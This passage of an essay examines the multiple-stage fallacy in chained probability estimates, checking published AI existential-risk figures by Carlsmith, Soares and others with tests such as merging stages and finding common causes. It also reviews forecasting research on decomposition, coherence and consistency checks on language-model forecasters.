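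The test also has a serious flaw in that it misses anyone who doesn't update at all, though it catches people who update more in one direction than the other. Someone who ignores the connection between the sponsor and the painting will multiply 50% by 30% in one order and 30% by 50% in the other. She gets 15% both times and passes, although the right answer is 20%.

People's estimates can be very inconsistent when the order of the stages changes. In *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) gave 57 students a story about a woman whose jewellery is stolen. On average the students gave a 1.5% chance that her son Chad was the thief, and about three quarters of them gave exactly zero. One group then learned that Chad had wrecked a friend's car and needed money to repair it, and their average rose to 34%. The other group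 instead estimated how likely the claim about the car was, giving an average of 40% at first and 79% once they knew that Chad was the thief.

The chance that Chad wrecked the car and stole the jewels is 40% × 34%, or 13.6%, if we start from the car, and 1.5% × 79%, or 1.2%, if we start from the theft. In a second experiment, 58 students answered questions about a husband with gambling debts, and the two results were 16% and 1.3%. No student answered in both directions, and multiplying averages can mislead just as multiplying medians can. But the researchers also compared individual students' answers, and the two directions differed by far more than chance would explain.

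Basieva and colleagues model these jumps with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of questions can matter. A simpler explanation is that the students hadn't thought of any reason for Chad to steal. If there was a 40% chance that he had wrecked the car, and wrecking it would make him 34% likely to be the thief, then the probability that he was the thief should have been at least 13.6% before anyone mentioned the wreck. The students may also have assumed that a wrecked car must be in a crime story for a reason, which would make the 34% too high. In either case, they changed their minds by more than was consistent with their starting estimates, which is the opposite of the mistake that Yudkowsky put first. The practical lesson for an estimator is to try an order that doesn't begin with the event she finds hardest to imagine.

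### Merging stages

Merging replaces two or more neighbouring stages with one. The director's corrected figures for the builders and the inspectors are 70% and 80%, which multiply to 56%. She can also estimate directly how likely it is, assuming planning permission, that the builders finish on time and the inspectors then pass the building. If she says 65%, her estimates are inconsistent, and she knows which two stages to check. Merging all the stages gives the estimate for "every stage happens" that she compared with her product earlier, but she couldn't locate the problem from that comparison.

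The appendix to Carlsmith's report has a three-premise version of his argument. It drops the premise about incentives and combines the last three into one. Soares used the same version to give his own figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems | 65% | 85% |
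| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **Product of three premises** | **4.6%** | **77%** |
| **Product of six premises** | **5.1%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith's long and short lists of premises multiply out to similar probabilities because he tried to keep them consistent, so their agreement can't show that the number of premises had no effect on his answer. If the long list had pulled his answer down, adjusting the short list to match would have reproduced the error.

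The individual figures are more informative. Carlsmith gave the premise that safe systems are much harder to build 40% on the long list and 35% on the short one. He explained that the short list doesn't assume strong incentives, and that without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. He put strong incentives at 80%, and 80% × 40% is 32%, so the remaining three points have to come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives. The premise therefore has a 15% chance in those cases. Swapping the two premises also gives a figure he never stated. If safe systems are much harder to build, the chance of strong incentives is 32/35, or 91%. Anyone who uses his numbers should check that they believe both the 15% and the 91%.

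The three-premise list covers every catastrophe that fits the six premises, plus catastrophes without strong incentives, so its product should be higher than the six-premise list's. Instead, it is slightly lower. Carlsmith's 20% would have to be at least 23% for the two products to match. He gave both as about 5%, so the discrepancy is probably just rounding.

Soares had guessed that the long list would give him a lower answer than 77%. To test this, he chose six probabilities off the cuff, to the nearest 5%: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy, and expected his conditional probabilities to rise if he thought about them longer.

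Some drop would be legitimate, because the longer list covers fewer catastrophes. But Soares gave strong incentives 100%, so the two lists cover almost the same catastrophes. The premise about safe systems is therefore the same question on both lists, yet he gave it 95% the first time and 90% the second. That change alone lowers 77% to 73%, and it is unrelated to the number of stages. The other four points come from the end of the list, where he gave 95% to a single merged premise but 95%, 95% and 100% to its parts, which multiply to 90%. Only this second half of the drop looks like the effect he was testing for. It is a single five-point step, and he had already said which way he expected the answer to move.

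Soares thought three stages were better than six, because moderate answers of 50% at each stage then give 12.5% instead of about 1.5%. Two stages would give 25% and one would give 50%, but these differences come only from the number of stages, not from anything about AI. An estimator can merge stages to see how much her final answer depends on the format. If it rises every time she combines two stages, she has been giving the same moderate probability whatever the question.

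She can merge only so many stages before she loses the argument. Carlsmith replied that even the intuitive case has at least two separate parts, that AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and he considered three parts "pretty minimal". A reasonable person could be unsure about each of his three for unrelated reasons. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* used a more personal standard, merging the last three premises because splitting them up hadn't helped the commenter's own intuitions, even though none of them seemed silly.

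### Finding a common cause

If merging stages raises the answer, they may share a cause that the estimator overlooked when she judged them one by one. Overlooking it can make the product far too low, as with Soares's 15 conditions for survival. Carlsmith advised making such a cause a separate premise, and gave Trump's skill as a campaigner as an example. When stages share a cause, their conditional probabilities should rise from one stage to the next.

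Suppose a catastrophe requires five stages, and the world is either "hard" or "easy". There is a 30% chance that it is hard, in which case each stage has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each stage has a 30% chance. Within either world, the stages don't affect one another. Before any stage has happened, each one has a 30% × 90% + 70% × 30% = 48% chance. An estimator who treats the stages as independent raises 48% to the fifth power and gets about 2.5%.

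The correct answer is 30% × 0.9⁵ + 70% × 0.3⁵, or about 18%. The conditional probabilities have to rise because each stage that happens is evidence that the world is hard.

| Stage | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 79% | 78% | 24% |
| 4 | 92% | 85% | 20% |
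| 5 | 97% | 88% | 18% |

Someone who sees that the figures should rise, but raises each only half as far as she should, gets just under 8%. This is the subtler version of the mistake that Yudkowsky described, and here it makes her estimate miss more than half of the risk. Reordering won't help her, because the five stages are interchangeable and she gets the same wrong answer in any order.

Making the cause a premise makes the calculation much easier. She multiplies 30% for the hard world by 90% five times, which gives 17.7%, then adds 0.2% for catastrophes in the easy world, for a total of 17.9%. She no longer has to work out how surprised she would be after four stages, because she has already supposed that the world is hard. The answer now depends mostly on the chance of a hard world. If that chance is 10%, the risk is 6%, and if it is 50%, the risk is 30%.

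The cause needs a description that doesn't depend on the outcomes it is meant to explain. If "hard" only means "the sort of world where all these things happen", the 30% is just a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Something like "training gives developers little control over their systems' goals" is better, because people could find evidence for or against it without knowing whether a catastrophe happens.

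In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested a few reasons why the premises might be correlated, including general human incompetence and a fast takeoff, in which AI abilities grow very quickly and perhaps in a single project. He was also considering raising the probability of his fifth premise to reflect a closer link between a trillion dollars of damage and total loss of control. But he saw no inherent reason for the difficulty of alignment to go with an early arrival date or a poor response from society. His best candidate for a link between those was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky proved right about one question, that would be a reason to trust him on the others, even if the questions were unrelated.

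Carlsmith turned this into an argument with two premises: that AGI arrives by 2070, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right to think catastrophe likely if it does. Someone who estimates the risk this way must decide how much to trust particular people, which is uncomfortable, but she was already relying on such a judgment if their views shaped her estimates for the separate stages.

### Correlations between reviewers

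In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum writer called AronT used the twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report to look for links between its premises. AronT converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds and calculated how the answers to each pair of premises varied together. The correlations were mostly positive. Reviewers who thought safe systems would be much harder to build also tended to think that power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control. AronT suggested that both answers reflected a general expectation of sudden jumps in ability. Reviewers who expected strong incentives also tended to expect serious damage, perhaps because they thought society copes badly with powerful incentives.

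AronT warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. There were only a dozen reviewers, AronT left one out, and Soares's three figures had to be spread across six premises. The correlations also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because each premise appears in several pairs.

Even with a thousand reviewers, a correlation between people's answers for different stages wouldn't prove that the events depend on each other, because some people may simply give higher numbers than others. If a pessimist gives 80% to each of two stages and an optimist gives 20% to each, their answers are perfectly correlated, yet both may regard the stages as independent and correctly multiply to get 64% and 4%. And because the form asked for conditional probabilities, the same pattern could appear whether or not the reviewers had updated properly on the earlier premises.

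The disagreement matters more to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. A reader might give an 80% chance that Carlsmith's six figures are right and a 20% chance that Soares's are. If she averages their answers premise by premise and then multiplies, she gets a risk of 10%. The correct calculation averages the two products instead, and gives 80% × 5.1% + 20% × 69%, or 18%.

The difference comes from what she would learn if the first three premises held. Carlsmith's figures give a 21% chance that all three hold, and Soares's give 77%. If they do hold, her trust in Soares's figures should rise from 20% to 48%, and her probability for the other three premises should be 56%. Carlsmith can consistently put those three at 25% because he holds a single view, but anyone who gives real weight to both views must raise their probability for the later premises if the earlier ones hold.

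AronT thought this was the main reason estimates come out too low. People usually estimate the risk from AI because someone else disagrees with them about it. Each stage that happens is then evidence for the other person's way of thinking, and an estimator who has never found that way of thinking convincing will struggle to reason from it. AronT compared the estimator to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even for an unrelated reason.

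How far she should move depends on how much the two sides disagreed about the stages that have happened. Carlsmith gave strong incentives a probability of 80% and Soares gave them 100%, so if those incentives appeared, that would favour Soares's figures by only 5 to 4. Most of the evidence for Soares's figures in the first three premises comes from the third, which Carlsmith put at 40% and Soares at 90%.

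### Splitting a stage

Splitting stages can reveal requirements that are easy to miss in a shorter list. Carlsmith wrote in his appendix that expanding his argument into many more premises might well be valuable for this reason, though he didn't attempt it.

Suppose the museum director splits "the builders finish by April" into the structure, the roof and the heating. When she comes to the heating, she rings the engineers and learns that they have no free weeks until late March. She is right to lower her 70% to 50%, because she hadn't taken this into account in her original estimate.

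She could also have divided the work into ten tasks, decided that each was very likely to go well, and given each one 90%. Her estimate would then fall from 70% to 35%, although she had learned nothing new. To keep it at 70%, the ten figures would have to average about 96.5%. It is hard to tell 90% from 96.5% when judging whether the plasterers will turn up, but over ten tasks that difference halves the estimate.

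The commenter who merged Carlsmith's last three premises gave an extreme example of this. Someone could add dozens of plausible-sounding factors, such as "and false vacuum decay hasn't happened yet" (a hypothetical event that would destroy the universe). If a forecaster is too modest to go above 99% on any of them, ten are enough to lower the estimate for a certain outcome from 100% to about 90%. The commenter pointed out that leaving a factor off the list is the same as giving it 100%, so since nobody objects to the omission, nobody should object to the 100%.

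Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used ten stages to estimate that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. Ten stages at 60% each would multiply to about 0.6%, so each figure in a list that long is worth defending separately.

Soares wrote that good conditional probabilities would become so extreme as the list went on that nobody could lower the total by dividing the claim into more steps. An estimator can check for this by writing down the probability of a stage before she splits it and comparing it with the product of the parts. If the product is lower, she should be able to name the fact that lowered it, as the director could with the heating engineers. If she can't, she should raise the probabilities of the parts until their product matches her original estimate, or put the stage back together.

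## Do these checks make forecasts more accurate?

Nobody can yet tell whether Carlsmith's figures or Soares's are closer to the truth. Researchers have tested methods like these on questions whose answers they already knew or would learn within months. Most of the experiments test only one component of a check, such as breaking an estimate into parts or making probabilities coherent, and few come close to testing a whole check.

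### Estimating quantities in parts

The best-known support for breaking problems down comes from experiments on quantities, not probabilities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. For the tobacco question, the others estimated components such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much tobacco each smoker used, and these estimates were combined into an answer by simple arithmetic.

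The researchers made 13 comparisons across three groups of students. Estimating in parts was significantly more accurate than estimating directly in nine comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts. The method helped most where the students knew least, but the improved answers could still be far off. When one group estimated how many postcards a radio contest had received, the typical error fell from a factor of 831 to 148.

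MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the method can also make estimates less accurate. They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten questions. The table shows the average factor by which people were wrong on six of the questions, where 1 means a perfect estimate.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
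| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Estimating in parts helped on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, and hurt on three of the four with answers of a few thousand or less. MacGregor and Armstrong think people have little feel for very large numbers and do better when they can avoid them. A risk of 5% or 50% isn't that extreme, so this advantage probably doesn't apply to most estimates in the AI debate, though it might apply to a risk of one in a hundred million.

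They also wanted parts that were easier to estimate than the whole and whose errors did not run in the same direction. Multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives an answer 44% too high. If six stages are each estimated 10% too low, their product is 47% too low. If the errors are the same size but independent, some cancel out and the product is typically wrong by about a quarter. Critics of stepwise estimates think the errors do run in the same direction. If they are right, these experiments give little reason to trust a product of many stages.

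### Estimating probabilities in parts

There is much less evidence on probabilities, and it conflicts. *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) comes closest to comparing a product of probabilities with a direct estimate. In the study, 36 people forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. They gave probabilities for single events, for one event given another, and for combinations of events. The researchers then calculated the probabilities of the combinations from the simpler answers and compared the results with the direct estimates.

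The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) They were also no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. This surprised the researchers, who had expected dividing the problem to help. With only 36 forecasters, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but the result doesn't support either side's preferred method.

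*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), by contrast, reports that answers built from conditional probabilities were more accurate than direct ones. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. Each indirect answer averaged two probabilities from the student, one if the related event was true and one if it wasn't, weighted by how likely each case was, like the formula that allowed for leakage in a survival chain. The indirect answers also changed less when the students took the questionnaire again. The paper attributes the gain to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme answers.

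That benefit may not extend to a chain of stages. A weighted average always lies between the two conditional probabilities, and errors in them can offset each other. A chain multiplies its probabilities, so six stages at 70% each give 12%. The experiment therefore supports using a tree that covers every case, or making a common cause a premise, more than it supports multiplying a list of stages.

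In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Henrion, Fischer and Mullin studied probability distributions for uncertain quantities rather than single best guesses. They found that decomposition helped less than the early work on quantities had suggested. In a 2009 review, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe found little evidence on whether decomposition improves calibration, and warned that multiplying biased parts magnifies the bias.

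They suggested letting people break a problem down in their own way, since a researcher's list might not match how a forecaster thinks about the question. Armstrong and colleagues had tried something similar. The 11 students who made their own breakdowns did slightly worse than 11 others who were given one, though the difference could have been due to chance. It remains unclear whether someone checking Carlsmith's estimate should use his premises or write her own.

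### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

The 1988 experiment found no significant correlation between coherence and calibration, and neither did a 1994 study by George Wright and other colleagues. One might expect coherent people to be better forecasters, because someone whose two chains can't both be right has made a mistake somewhere. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, think these studies were too small to settle the matter. They also object to how the studies measured coherence. If someone's probabilities added up to too much on one question and too little on another, the errors could cancel out and make an erratic forecaster look coherent.

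Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether accurate forecasters are also more coherent. They gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. The first of their two surveys included 173 superforecasters. On the tests of coherence, the superforecasters did as well as the other groups or better. But good forecasters may be coherent because they are intelligent and careful, in which case making someone else's estimates coherent wouldn't give that person the same skill.

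Coherence has proved more useful for deciding whose answers to trust. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved on a plain average by up to 30%. Their 58 students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Other teams had already reported gains from similar weighting in forecasts of sports results, the economy and American presidential elections.

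When Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers, weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4%. The weighting worked better when students had to go through all the other topics before returning to the same one. By then, students who were guessing had forgotten their earlier answers, but those who knew that Armstrong was first still gave matching ones. This supports leaving a gap before estimating the opposite outcome, as the museum director did. Agreement between answers given minutes apart may only show that the forecaster remembers the first one.

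Checking that an event and its complement add up to 100% can mislead. In the same data, people who had no idea often answered 50% to both, which made them look perfectly coherent. Karvetski and colleagues got more accurate results when they left this rule out of their measure of coherence. Coherence on other topics was also a weak guide to who was right on a given one, and it hardly helped at all when students had judged the related statements together.

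Collins and colleagues found a larger gain of up to 38% in a second dataset, in which 2,858 people worked out the probability that a turtle belonged to a particular species. But the participants had all the information they needed to calculate the answer, so they could get it right just by following the rules of probability. Still, four people answered 50% to every question. When the method gave nearly all the weight to the most coherent participants, large groups sometimes did worse because they were more likely to include one of those four.

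### Arguing for the opposite

A survival chain also makes the estimator look for reasons her first conclusion might be wrong. Intelligence agencies teach a method with a similar purpose, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the rival explanations along one side of a grid and the evidence along the other, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

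*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the detainee. Half had just taken a course in the method and had to use it. The other half could work however they liked, and they were slightly more accurate and more coherent. However, the method ignores evidence in favour of an explanation, and a survival chain doesn't, so this result doesn't show that considering the opposite is useless.

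Both groups gave higher probabilities to tribes judged separately than to the same tribes judged together. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that naming the parts of an event brings more evidence for it to mind. Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's answers to make them coherent and averaged the results across analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%, but averaging can improve accuracy by itself, so the whole gain can't be attributed to coherence.

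Forecasting tournaments provide some indirect evidence. In a series run by the American intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, some forecasters received less than an hour of training. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that their accuracy scores were 6% to 11% better than an untrained group's. The first year's course included making probabilities add up correctly, challenging assumptions and considering the best and worst cases.

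The training covered many other things too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that when forecasters noted which of the taught principles they had used, only one was associated with significantly better forecasts: looking at how often similar events had happened before. Nobody has that kind of record for AI catastrophes. He also describes superforecasters appointing a "red team" to argue against the group's view. His source was an interview with one superforecaster, so it is evidence that some good forecasters do this, but not that doing so makes them more accurate.

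### Consistency checks on language models

Language models make it much easier to test the checks at scale, because a researcher can ask a model related questions separately without worrying that it remembers its earlier answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this with eight models, all now well behind the best ones. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, and the researchers knew the outcomes.

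They built sets of related questions to test ten rules of probability. One of their measures of inconsistency was the guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers, as in Nau's bookmaker example. They compared this with each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. A high correlation in the table means that models that broke the rule more badly also made worse forecasts.

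| Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) × P(B\|A) × P(C\|A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The three-event check is the comparison the museum director made between her product and her estimate for the whole list. It predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the opposite-outcome check gave contradictory results. One likely reason is that a model can pass the opposite-outcome check by answering 50% to everything, but it then fails the three-event check because its product is 12.5% and its direct estimate is 50%.

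These correlations come from a small number of models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. General ability doesn't seem to fully explain the correlations, since the models' error rates on a standard exam correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. The measure records the size of an inconsistency but not its direction, so it can't show whether the models' products tended to be too low. Inconsistency was common even in OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, which failed the three-event check on 30% of the website sets and 54% of the news sets.

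Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a smaller model's forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program asked the model related questions and replaced its answers with the coherent probabilities that best exploited any conflict between them. The new forecasts followed the chosen rule more closely, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. The researchers enforced only three rules, including the one for opposites. They didn't enforce either of the chain-rule checks that had best predicted accuracy, so enforcing those might still help.

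This result is consistent with the theorem that an incoherent forecaster can always reduce her total penalty, because the theorem concerns the total across all the related questions. The forecast she cares about can still get worse. Suppose she gives 90% to an event and 30% to its complement, then adjusts them to 80% and 20%. If the event happens, her total squared penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the penalty on her forecast for the event itself rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

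### Reconciling forecasts by looking for new facts

In a more recent system, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several AI agents research the same question separately and each give a probability. When a language model merged these forecasts into one, it gave too much weight to unusual ones and did substantially worse than a plain average. Results were better with a supervising agent that identified what the forecasters disagreed about, searched for the missing facts, and only then gave a probability. The complete system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions.

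This fits the advice to look for missing scenarios before adjusting two chains with a formula. But the agents all forecast the same outcome, and none had to build a chain for the opposite one. They could also look things up, while someone reconciling two estimates for 2070 will often need facts that don't exist yet.

A less accurate forecast can still improve a more accurate one when the two are combined. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. Combining a product of step probabilities with a direct estimate could also help if their errors are different enough, though nobody has shown that they are.

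Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge towards 50%, for example by giving 60% to something that deserves 85%. They corrected this by pushing the final probabilities away from 50%, which improved accuracy. Hedging by that much at each of six stages would lower the product from 38% to less than 5%. It would still be a mistake to apply the same correction to Carlsmith's figures, because nobody has measured his bias on questions like these, as the researchers could for the models by using questions with known answers.

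### From short-range questions to 2070

Most of the forecasting experiments covered weeks or months. The tournament questions generally asked about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a forecaster can tell a 0.4% risk from a 2% one. According to Kokotajlo, political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will have answers by 2028. These should provide evidence over a somewhat longer period.

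Feedback also affects accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe think weather forecasters give good probabilities partly because they make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. They conclude that for events in the far future, an analyst can only make the probabilities coherent. They compare this to measuring with a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives consistent but wrong answers. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% and Soares's of 77% could each belong to a coherent set of probabilities, but at least one of them would still be far from the truth.

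None of these experiments tested whether forecasts improve when people build a separate chain of stages for the opposite outcome and reconcile it with the first, and there seems to be no published test of that procedure. Researchers could run one on short-range questions that naturally have stages, such as whether a bill will pass two chambers and be signed by the end of the year. They could randomly assign forecasters to give a direct estimate, build one chain, or build both and reconcile them, and then compare the groups' Brier scores. They would need a great many questions to learn anything about unlikely events, since only about five of 100 events with a 5% chance each would happen.

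## Have the checks changed published AI risk estimates?

Until someone runs such a trial, another way to judge the checks is to see whether they have led people to change their estimates of AI risk. A check counts as changing an estimate if the author published different figures before and after it and gives the check as the reason. This excludes authors who restated an argument but kept their number, and critics who checked someone else's estimate without persuading its author.

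The checks have changed hardly any published AI risk estimates. The clearest case comes from a blogger, who decided a year later that the check had made his answer much worse. Kokotajlo comes close. His six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% and attributed the gap partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. He described 65% as his real view, so the comparison affected the number he reported more than his belief. Soares's estimate fell from 77% to 69% when he split three premises into six, but he attributed the drop to the longer list and kept 77%.

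### Carlsmith's rise from 5% to more than 10%

Carlsmith published his first estimate in April 2021 and revised it to more than 10% in a note of May 2022. Soares's criticism appeared between the two, but it's unclear whether it influenced the change, because Carlsmith gave no reason in the note and didn't say which premises he had revised.

The original figures rule out the explanation that Carlsmith only became more confident that the dangerous systems would arrive by 2070. Even raising his first premise from 65% to 100% would lift the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Adding the percentage point or two that he allowed for catastrophes outside his premises still leaves it just short of 10%. So unless he greatly increased that allowance, he must have raised at least one of the later premises.

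Carlsmith had told Soares he was considering raising the probability of the fifth premise. To bring the product to 10%, that change alone would have to be from 40% to 78%. Smaller increases across all six premises would have about the same effect. For example, 72%, 85%, 49%, 72%, 49% and 96% give a product of 10.2%, and none is more than nine points above the original figure. The total therefore doesn't show whether Carlsmith accepted the argument about linked stages, stopped avoiding high probabilities, or became more worried about AI.

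The new figure may also cover slightly more than the old one. The 5% was for catastrophes in which all six premises hold, while one version of the note describes the new number as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He allows only a percentage point or two for this difference.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after seeing the superforecasters' results in 2023. He was giving weight to their forecasts, not correcting a fault in his own chain of premises. Restating the premises in other forms had left his published total at about 5%.

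### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog set out his five reasons for optimism about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*.

| Why catastrophe might not happen | Probability, if the earlier reasons fail | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
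| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems aren't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He thought his list differed from Nate Silver's stages for Donald Trump's candidacy. A candidate who has got through the first three stages will very probably get through the rest, but he didn't think catastrophe would be close to certain even if AI were misaligned and there had been no near-misses.

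He also ran the quick version of the complement check, asking himself why he was more than 97% confident that things would go well. People he respected gave much higher estimates of the risk, including about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and about a third from Eli Lifland. He wrote that this pushed him towards a higher number, but he didn't say how much higher and left the total at 2.6%.

He notes in a footnote that someone who found the whole subject too hard and gave 50% to all five steps would get 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. He took this as a sign that people who are uncertain about the steps would still reach an answer near his own estimate. By Soares's argument, five moderate answers would give about 3% on any subject, so the match doesn't support the estimate.

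Harms suggested merging the second and third reasons into one stage with a 91% chance, because in both, somebody manages to align the systems. Merging them doesn't change the total, since two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%. But an author who has written 70% twice may not have noticed that he is 91% confident that alignment will succeed if anyone builds superintelligent agents. If he would have said 75% when asked directly, the total becomes 7.2%.

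Harms had a more specific complaint about conditioning, which was that the third stage double counts some reasons for optimism. By that stage, ordinary training has already failed to make the systems safe, yet the reasons for optimism include steering the systems by reinforcement learning (rewarding the behaviour their makers want) and training them in many different environments. This complaint is better evidence of the fallacy than the low total is, because it identifies reasons that shouldn't count. Other reasons on the list, such as reading a system's internal workings or using AI to help with the research, might still justify some optimism. If removing the repeated reasons lowered the stage's probability from 70% to 40%, the risk would double to 5.2%.

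The boundary between those two stages is also unclear. Bentham's Bulldog described ordinary training as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Harms later added a correction, prompted by another reader, that the blogger had probably meant the usual alignment methods in general. This broader reading weakens Harms's objections to RLHF itself, but it increases the overlap between the stages, because the failure of the second would rule out even more of the methods that the third relies on.

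Harms found another overlap by asking what the first stage meant. Bentham's Bulldog told him that the stage covered the whole period into the very distant future and included the possibility of a global ban. The fourth stage also relies on people shutting the systems down, after a near-miss. An estimator who includes a ban in both stages must base the fourth-stage figure only on worlds where no earlier ban has worked.

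According to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog readily acknowledged some of the problems and updated in response, but his post records only one changed probability. He had believed that advanced models could run only in data centres. When he learned that they might soon run on a personal computer, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI could defeat humanity from 70% to 80%, which raised the product from 2.3% to 2.6%. This was a factual correction, and Harms's rebuttal already uses the later figure.

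Loose wording in the post affects the total more than that correction does. The text gives "around coinflip odds" that a near-miss would save humanity, while the list gives 60%. Using 50% would raise the total to 3.2%. Bentham's Bulldog later defended the post on Doom Debates, a show about AI risk.

### A ten-stage estimate of when AGI arrives

The checks could in principle make a much larger difference to a longer chain, such as the one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. Their steps cover software, hardware, and social and political conditions. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

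If ten stages were equally likely, raising each from about 58% to about 79% would increase the overall estimate from 0.4% to 10%. To reach 10%, a critic would have to dispute several stages, because even removing the 16% stage would raise the estimate only to 2.5%.

A good test here would be to merge the steps into the three groups and estimate each group's probability directly. If the groups were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 16% for the product to be 0.4%. If the estimator's answers were nearer 50%, she would get about 12.5% and should look for the steps that account for the difference.

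Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a reasonable case for using a long list. Their definition excludes AI that outperforms people but costs too much, as well as cheap AI that is good at only some kinds of work. AI must meet every requirement, so each one adds a way to fall short. They also valued the method for drawing attention to futures in which AI makes great progress but still doesn't meet the definition. Progress should raise the probabilities of the steps it affects, but it doesn't refute an estimate like this on its own.

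### Estimates that start from survival

Cappelen and colleagues invent people with different views of their four survival stories to show how much the risk varies. Each probability below assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| View | Science hits a barrier | Humanity bans the research | The AI's goals are safe | People detect and disable dangerous AI | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
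| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

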